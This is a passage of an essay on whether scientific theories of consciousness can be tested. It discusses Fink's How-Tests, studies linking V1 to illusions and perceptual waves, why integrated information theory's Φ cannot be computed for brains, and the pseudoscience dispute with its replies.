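This is a stronger requirement than supervenience, the view that an experience cannot change unless something in the brain changes too. Under supervenience, a barely noticeable change in a shade of red could require a massive and unsystematic change in brain activity. A How-Test would not work in such a brain, because we could not infer the difference in experience from the size of the neural difference. Even with the stronger requirement, a successful How-Test explains only why an experience has one feature rather than another. It might explain why a wave is slow, but not why there is any experience of a wave.

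Fink develops this requirement into a general position he calls direct neurophenomenal structuralism. On this view, a type of experience is defined by its similarities to and differences from other experiences, and these relations map directly onto relations in the brain. For example, an experience is of a certain shade of red because of its place among all the colours, not because of some intrinsic redness.

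Fink contrasts his view with indirect versions, including one by his co-author Holger Lyre, who connects experience to the brain through perceptual content. These versions need assumptions about how experience relates to content and how content relates to the brain. They also assume that every experience has content. Block has suggested that some may have none, a possibility he calls mental latex, and Fink would rather leave that question to future research.

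How-Tests still need some auxiliary hypotheses. If wave times had shown no relation to the area of V1, someone who believes V1 is the correlate could have replied that signals travel at different speeds in different brains. Genç and colleagues mention other explanations for the correlation they found, such as differences in the chemical messenger GABA or in the rhythm of neural activity. How-Tests still have an advantage over What-Tests here, because neuroscientists can investigate signal speed directly, whereas no theory of content is generally accepted.

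### Predictions fixed in advance

Fink requires researchers to state a hypothesis, before the experiment, about which brain structure corresponds to which structure in experience. He therefore excludes studies that use a trained classifier to predict what people see, such as a 2005 study by John-Dylan Haynes and Geraint Rees. A classifier uses whatever patterns in the recordings correlate with the experience. Its success shows that the experience can somehow be predicted from brain data, but its failure would not have made any particular hypothesis less credible. The same is true of Horikawa's dream study.

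The problem is the lack of a hypothesis, not the use of a classifier. COGITATE also used classifiers, but both sides had agreed in advance on which brain areas should allow successful decoding.

Fixing the prediction beforehand makes the evidence more independent of the hypothesis, because researchers cannot adjust the hypothesis to fit the result. Measuring the brain and the experience separately also helps. Schwarzkopf and colleagues mapped V1 and measured the illusions days or weeks apart. In the 2015 wave study, an assistant who did not know the participants' wave times also drew the borders of the visual areas, and the results were almost identical.

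Fink adds that the prediction is about the experience rather than any one sign of it. A verbal report, a judgement in a perceptual task and a shift of gaze may all indicate the same change. If they agree, the result is less likely to be due to a flaw in one method. Each of his three examples, however, relies mainly on one kind of response.

They also meet his demand for an advance hypothesis less clearly than he suggests. Schwarzkopf and colleagues expected the area of V1 to predict differences in perception, but they explained why a smaller V1 goes with a stronger illusion only after reporting the result. In the 2015 wave study, the researchers had earlier evidence pointing to V1, but they examined V1, V2 and V3 and also discussed the role of cortical distance afterwards. "Predicts" in the titles of these papers means that one measurement correlates with another. In Fink's terms, the studies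 may belong partly to the stage at which researchers form a hypothesis, and the follow-ups are better tests of it. Schwarzkopf, Moutsiana and colleagues come closer to meeting his demand in *Cortical idiosyncrasies predict the perception of object size*. They start from the hypothesis that the brain infers size from activity in V1, and predict from it that peculiarities of a person's V1 should explain that person's judgements of size.

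### Experience or visual processing?

How-Tests depend on what people report or how they perform, and both can be unreliable. Fink accepts this because he thinks a science of consciousness needs first-person methods at every stage, and How-Tests use them to check a neuroscientific hypothesis. He also points out that reliability comes in degrees. Researchers can reduce errors by testing rested people without distractions and by showing them things they can see clearly, as the three studies did.

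Differences between reports need not be errors either. Fink thinks people probably do have different experiences under the same conditions. The correlation between their reports and a separate measurement of V1's area gives some support to this, because careless or random answers would be unlikely to produce it. People's answers were also consistent over time, with a correlation of 0.79 between wave times measured six weeks apart in the 2015 study.

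But consistent reports do not show that V1 is a correlate of the experience. The length of a person's eyeball predicts how blurred distant objects look to them without glasses, yet nobody thinks the experience occurs in the eyeball, which affects the signals that reach the brain. The area of V1 might likewise affect the signals that other regions turn into an experience.

Schwarzkopf and Rees found that people's ability to tell the sizes of isolated objects apart was unrelated to V1 area or to the strength of the illusion. This makes the simplest version of this objection less plausible, because it means V1 area does not just track how good people are at judging size. But the illusion could still arise in unconscious processing that shapes the experience.

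It is also unclear whether the effect originates in V1. *Effects of cortical distance on the Ebbinghaus and Delboeuf illusions* reports that the Ebbinghaus illusion weakens, but does not disappear, when the central circle and the surrounding ones are shown to different eyes. This suggests a role for V1, where many cells still respond to only one eye, but higher areas may contribute too. According to *Perceiving object size in pictures involves high-level processing*, the change in V1 activity for the Ponzo illusion may come from feedback from higher areas, or it may reflect only an early stage of visual processing. The 2015 wave study also could not distinguish between feedback and connections within the early areas. This uncertainty matters when such results are used to test recurrent processing theory.

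Earlier fMRI research by Sang-Hun Lee and colleagues more directly challenges the case for V1. They found that wave-like activity continued there when participants attended to something else and were presumably unaware of the wave. If participants were unaware of it, the activity is not sufficient for experiencing a wave. Genç and colleagues caution that something other than rivalry may have caused the activity, because rivalry seems to stop when people pay no attention to the images.

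These studies also don't fit the form of a sufficiency test. V1 has the same area whether a person is awake or in dreamless sleep, so its area alone cannot be sufficient for any experience. Only activity in V1 could be sufficient, with the area affecting what that activity is like. The studies do not identify what makes that activity conscious, since all their participants were awake and looking at the images.

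Fink acknowledges that How-Tests mainly concern differences within experience, not the difference between being conscious and being unconscious. He refers to a 2023 chapter he wrote with Lukas Kob, *Can structuralist theories be general theories of consciousness?*, for discussion of this limit. An unconscious process might have the same structure as an experience, so structure alone may not be enough to make a process conscious. How-Tests avoid the doubtful cases that trouble Which-Tests and When-Tests because they don't try to determine whether something is conscious, as those tests do.

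## Is integrated information theory testable? Fink and the pseudoscience dispute

IIT and global workspace theory are meant to explain what makes a process conscious at all, a question How-Tests leave open. Neither primarily describes brain tissue. Fink thinks such theories are harder to test than those built from neural data, because researchers first have to translate the terms of a theory like IIT into descriptions of the brain. If a prediction fails, a defender can blame the translation and keep the theory.

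Fink's example is higher-order thought theory, according to which a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in it. Most neuroscientists look for these thoughts in the prefrontal cortex, but Fink points out that they might occur in any area that responds in a specific and reliable way to input from lower sensory areas. If someone clearly sees a red light while their prefrontal cortex shows no relevant activity, this counts against the theory only if the thoughts occur in the prefrontal cortex, which doesn't follow from the theory.

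This assumption is harder to check than the ones How-Tests need, because it is unclear how to establish that a burst of prefrontal activity is a thought about seeing red. Fink therefore wants researchers to look first for NCC-makers that they can detect directly and describe in terms of neurons and their connections, and to leave computational descriptions for later.

### Why nobody has measured Φ in a brain

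Fink explicitly applies the objection to IIT. He writes that Φ might be an NCC-maker but is "hardly measurable in complex systems such as human brains". Researchers use stand-ins for it, so someone can blame any failed test on the stand-in.

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) are broadly sympathetic to IIT, but in *Integrated information theory* they argue that Φ is not even defined for a real brain. To calculate Φ, one has to divide a system into units, decide which states each unit can be in and choose the length of a time step. One then works out how much information the current state of the whole carries about its previous and next states, beyond what the parts carry separately. According to IIT, the division that matters is the one that gives the highest Φ, so one would have to compare every possible division, from large groups of neurons down to single particles.

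The calculation requires the probability of each next state given the present state alone. Under many divisions, what happens next also depends on what happened earlier, so the present state does not determine a single set of probabilities. This is true of brains under the divisions modellers normally use. The formula also treats all states as equally likely in advance, which makes no sense for a quantity such as a neuron's voltage, which varies continuously without precise limits. Researchers have applied the formula only to toy systems of a few on-off units without memory.

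Barrett and colleagues therefore object to the word "approximation", which Fink also uses, and argue that every measure of Φ in brain data so far has been a proxy. Newton's theory approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket because both give a definite answer and physicists can calculate how far apart the answers may be. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living because no formula connects the two.

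The most successful proxy is the perturbational complexity index. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. The response is simple and local in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, but more varied and widespread in awake people. Doctors have used the index to assess patients with brain injuries. IIT inspired this work, but Barrett and colleagues note that the results arguably fit global workspace theory equally well. Other proxies often moved in opposite directions when researchers changed the same setting in simple models. Unless researchers choose a proxy in advance, they could pick one that agrees with the theory by chance.

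Better scanners cannot solve this problem, because Φ lacks a definition and is not merely hard to measure. Barrett and colleagues do not know whether anyone can repair the formula. They distinguish strong IIT, which identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities in every physical system, from weak IIT, which looks for measurable correlates that help explain experience in particular experiments. Weak IIT is close to what Fink asks of a theory, but its successes are not evidence for strong IIT.

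IIT's accounts of felt space and time do not depend on calculating Φ. In a grid of connected units, the groups of neighbouring units overlap in the same pattern as the regions a person can pick out in their visual field. IIT's proponents use this overlap to explain why vision feels spatial, and they use one-way chains of units to explain why time feels as if it flows. Barrett and colleagues say that no other major theory offers anything similar. These accounts match structures in experience with structures in a network, so they might one day yield a How-Test. So far they rest on toy models, and a successful test would support the account of space or time without showing that Φ determines whether a system is conscious.

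### Translating the workspace

Fink's objection seems to apply to global workspace theory as well, though he does not mention the theory there. His list of terms that need translating does include "fame in the brain", Daniel Dennett's closely related idea. COGITATE failed to find the prefrontal response, for example, but another workspace theorist could reply that the broadcast does not need that part of the cortex. Agreeing on predictions in advance makes this reply harder for the theorists who took part, but other theorists made no such commitment.

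Global workspace theory is still easier to translate into measurable predictions than IIT. Its proponents may disagree about where the workspace is, but researchers can record a sudden, widespread burst of activity. IIT's proponents had to replace Φ with predictions about location, duration and synchronisation. When the lasting synchronisation they predicted failed to appear, they suggested that there had been too few electrodes in the right places. That explanation is reasonable, given how few electrodes there were in early visual areas, but it means the result does not count against the theory.

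Starting from neural data would not remove the problem entirely, because of what Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues call conceptual bleed. To use a button press or an fMRI signal as evidence, researchers have to interpret it in terms such as "perception" or "awareness", which rival theorists define differently. Researchers' theories then influence how they read the evidence that was supposed to decide between those theories. This problem affects Lamme's theory as much as Tononi's.

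### The letter and the replies

In September 2023, three months after the COGITATE team first presented its results, a group of researchers published an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. Its signatories, 124 according to the New York Times (2025), included Dennett and Bernard Baars, who first proposed global workspace theory. Fink is not among the letter's listed authors, and he does not seem to have commented publicly on the dispute. His 2024 paper, submitted three months after the letter appeared, does not mention the letter.

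The signatories objected to news reports that presented IIT as a leading theory that had passed an empirical test. They wrote that the COGITATE studies "only tested some idiosyncratic predictions made by certain theorists", which had no real logical connection to the theory's core ideas. They also found it unacceptable that IIT implies an inactive grid of logic gates can be conscious, possibly more so than a human, and that lab-grown clumps of brain tissue and early human fetuses probably are. They argued that, because of such panpsychist commitments, the theory should be labeled "pseudoscience" until it can be tested "as a whole". They also worried about its effect on decisions about coma patients, abortion and AI.

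Hakwan Lau, who helped write the letter and has his own theory of consciousness, had already reviewed the COGITATE paper for *Nature*. He complained that the team had not specified precisely enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. Another critic, the psychologist Joel Snyder, told *The New York Times* that other theories could have led to the same predictions.

The critics went further in March 2025, when Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argued in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, published in *Nature Neuroscience*, that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are "untestable even in principle". The letter had left open that the theory might become testable. Fink is not listed as a member of this group either, but Samuel Schwarzkopf and Geraint Rees are. Their study of V1 and size illusions is one of Fink's main examples of a good test. This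 is consistent with their criticism of IIT, since a hypothesis about V1 can be testable even if IIT is not.

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, replied in the same issue that IIT accounts for consciousness in "objective, testable terms" and has decades of mathematical and empirical work behind it. They think the accusation reveals a crisis in the dominant approach, computational functionalism, which treats consciousness as a matter of the computations a system performs. IIT starts from experience instead. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), members of Tononi's group, had already defended this starting point in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*. They agree that brain activity and behaviour are essential tools, but argue that science can also account objectively for subjective properties. Even if starting from experience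 is legitimate, it does not explain how to check a value of Φ.

In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) also examine the accusation critically and try to draw constructive lessons from it for the whole field. Liad Mudrik, who co-led the COGITATE study, answered it more directly. She told Scientific American (*Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*) that her team had tested IIT and falsified one of its predictions.

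### Hoel's defence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who did his doctorate with Tononi and later co-signed Tononi's 2025 reply, answered the letter a day after it appeared. In *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he accepts that COGITATE did not test IIT as a whole, but says that no experiment has tested global workspace theory as a whole either, and that the predictions on both sides were broad caricatures. A standard that excludes IIT would therefore also exclude its rivals.

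Hoel thinks critics find more faults in IIT because it is more precise. In principle, one can apply its formula to any system and get an answer. Nobody has said exactly what is necessary and sufficient for a workspace. He predicts that if someone did, a critic could design an absurd machine that met the conditions, such as a gigantic mechanical bulletin board, and workspace theory would count it as highly conscious.

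The objections of Barrett and colleagues refute Hoel's claim that IIT always gives an answer, at least for real systems. They also disagree with him about panpsychism: Hoel says that most things are not conscious according to IIT, whereas they argue that the theory implies conscious systems throughout space, nearly all of them minimal. They agree with him that the inactive grid's experience would be very bare, something like an empty space in which nothing happens. None of this shows whether the grid is conscious, and nobody has a way to find out. Odd consequences may make a theory less plausible, but they are not failed predictions.

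### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

The letter also cited the unfolding argument, from a 2019 paper by Adrien Doerig and colleagues. For any network with feedback connections, one can build a feed-forward network that responds to every input in practically the same way. IIT can assign a high Φ to the first network but gives the second a Φ of zero. Both would give the same reports, so no report could show that IIT is right about the difference.

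In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2021) argue that this is a problem for nearly every current theory. They divide the results of an experiment into two parts. Researchers feed prediction data, such as a brain scan, into the theory to predict an experience. They use inference data, such as a verbal report, to infer which experience occurred. If the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones, either the theory or the inference is wrong.

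Suppose that the two kinds of data are independent, meaning that a system's inner workings could change while its reports stayed the same. A woman says she sees a cat, and a theory correctly predicts this from her brain scan. Now suppose she is replaced with a system that gives the same report but works so differently inside that the theory predicts it sees a dog, or nothing. A researcher who relies on the report infers a cat in both cases. The theory's two predictions are incompatible, so at least one must conflict with that inference. Kleiner and Hoel prove that, given independence, such a replacement exists for every possible report unless the theory makes the same prediction about everything. They conclude that either the theory is already falsified or every inference from reports is wrong.

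A theorist could avoid this by tying predictions to reports, for example by holding that people are conscious of exactly the information they can report and using that same information to make the predictions. A prediction could then never conflict with a report. Kleiner and Hoel call this strict dependence and show that it makes experiments pointless, because unless a theory has already failed, no conceivable result would count against it. They say strict dependence arguably applies to global workspace theory. It does not seem to apply to the version that COGITATE tested, since that version's prediction about the prefrontal cortex failed.

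A testable theory would need something in between, which Kleiner and Hoel call lenient dependency. A system's inner workings and its reports would constrain each other, but the reports would not determine the prediction. They know of no current theory or method that achieves this.

The first half of the argument seems too strong. A researcher can trust a human who reports seeing a cat and distrust a machine that produces the same words, so the inferences need not all be wrong. Kleiner and Hoel consider restricting tests to humans but reject the idea, because it would mean ignoring animal behaviour and they think it probably would not work. Even in a human brain, magnetic stimulation might change the activity that a theory uses for its predictions without changing what the person reports.

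### What this means for Fink's reliance on reports

Fink's best tests already use only healthy adult humans. His definition of an NCC also covers only neural events, so a computer that gave human-like reports would not contradict it. IIT is more open to this kind of contradiction because it applies to every physical system.

Fink also avoids strict dependence, because a How-Test predicts the experience, not the report. A researcher can therefore predict a stronger illusion from a smaller V1 and then find no sign of it in the person's judgements.

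Independence within the human brain remains a problem, because researchers can measure the brain and the experience separately even if the two could not vary separately in Kleiner and Hoel's sense. V1 area correlates with illusion strength, so brains and reports tend to vary together in people. This looks like the partial dependence that Kleiner and Hoel are after, but their argument concerns what could happen as well as what usually does. If someone altered V1 and the person's judgements stayed the same, a defender of the V1 hypothesis could say that the experience had changed without the person being able to report it. Fink takes seriously the possibility of experiences that people cannot access, so he cannot dismiss this reply, and careful testing can at most make it less convincing.

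### What counts as testable

Fink holds that a hypothesis is testable to the degree that researchers can detect the feature it names. By this standard, IIT's claim about Φ is hard to test, while its prediction of lasting activity at the back of the brain is much easier to test. Klincewicz and colleagues ask a yes-or-no question instead, whether the core claims could be tested even in principle. The missing definition of Φ supports their position on the current formula. But a theorist might still repair the formula, so this problem alone does not show that IIT could never be tested.

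The letter's demand that the whole theory be testable is also stricter than Fink's. He requires a theory to imply some detectable correlate but allows it to include further claims, for example about what consciousness is for. Yet his account of crucial experiments supports part of the critics' complaint. A prediction that rival theories share cannot decide between them, and if a prediction does not follow from a theory's core, its failure does little to threaten the theory. Mudrik is right that one of IIT's predictions failed, but the failure did not force Tononi and his colleagues to change the theory. Lau told The New York Times that the COGITATE results did not seem to have affected either theory, which suggests that workspace theorists could also keep their theory unchanged.

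The participants also disagree about where the fault lies, and so about what researchers should do next. If Fink is right that the weak point is the translation into brain terms, theorists should commit to features that neuroscientists can detect. Answering Barrett and colleagues' objection requires new mathematics. If Kleiner and Hoel's argument holds for humans, researchers would need a new way of finding out what people experience, and replacing IIT with global workspace theory would not help.
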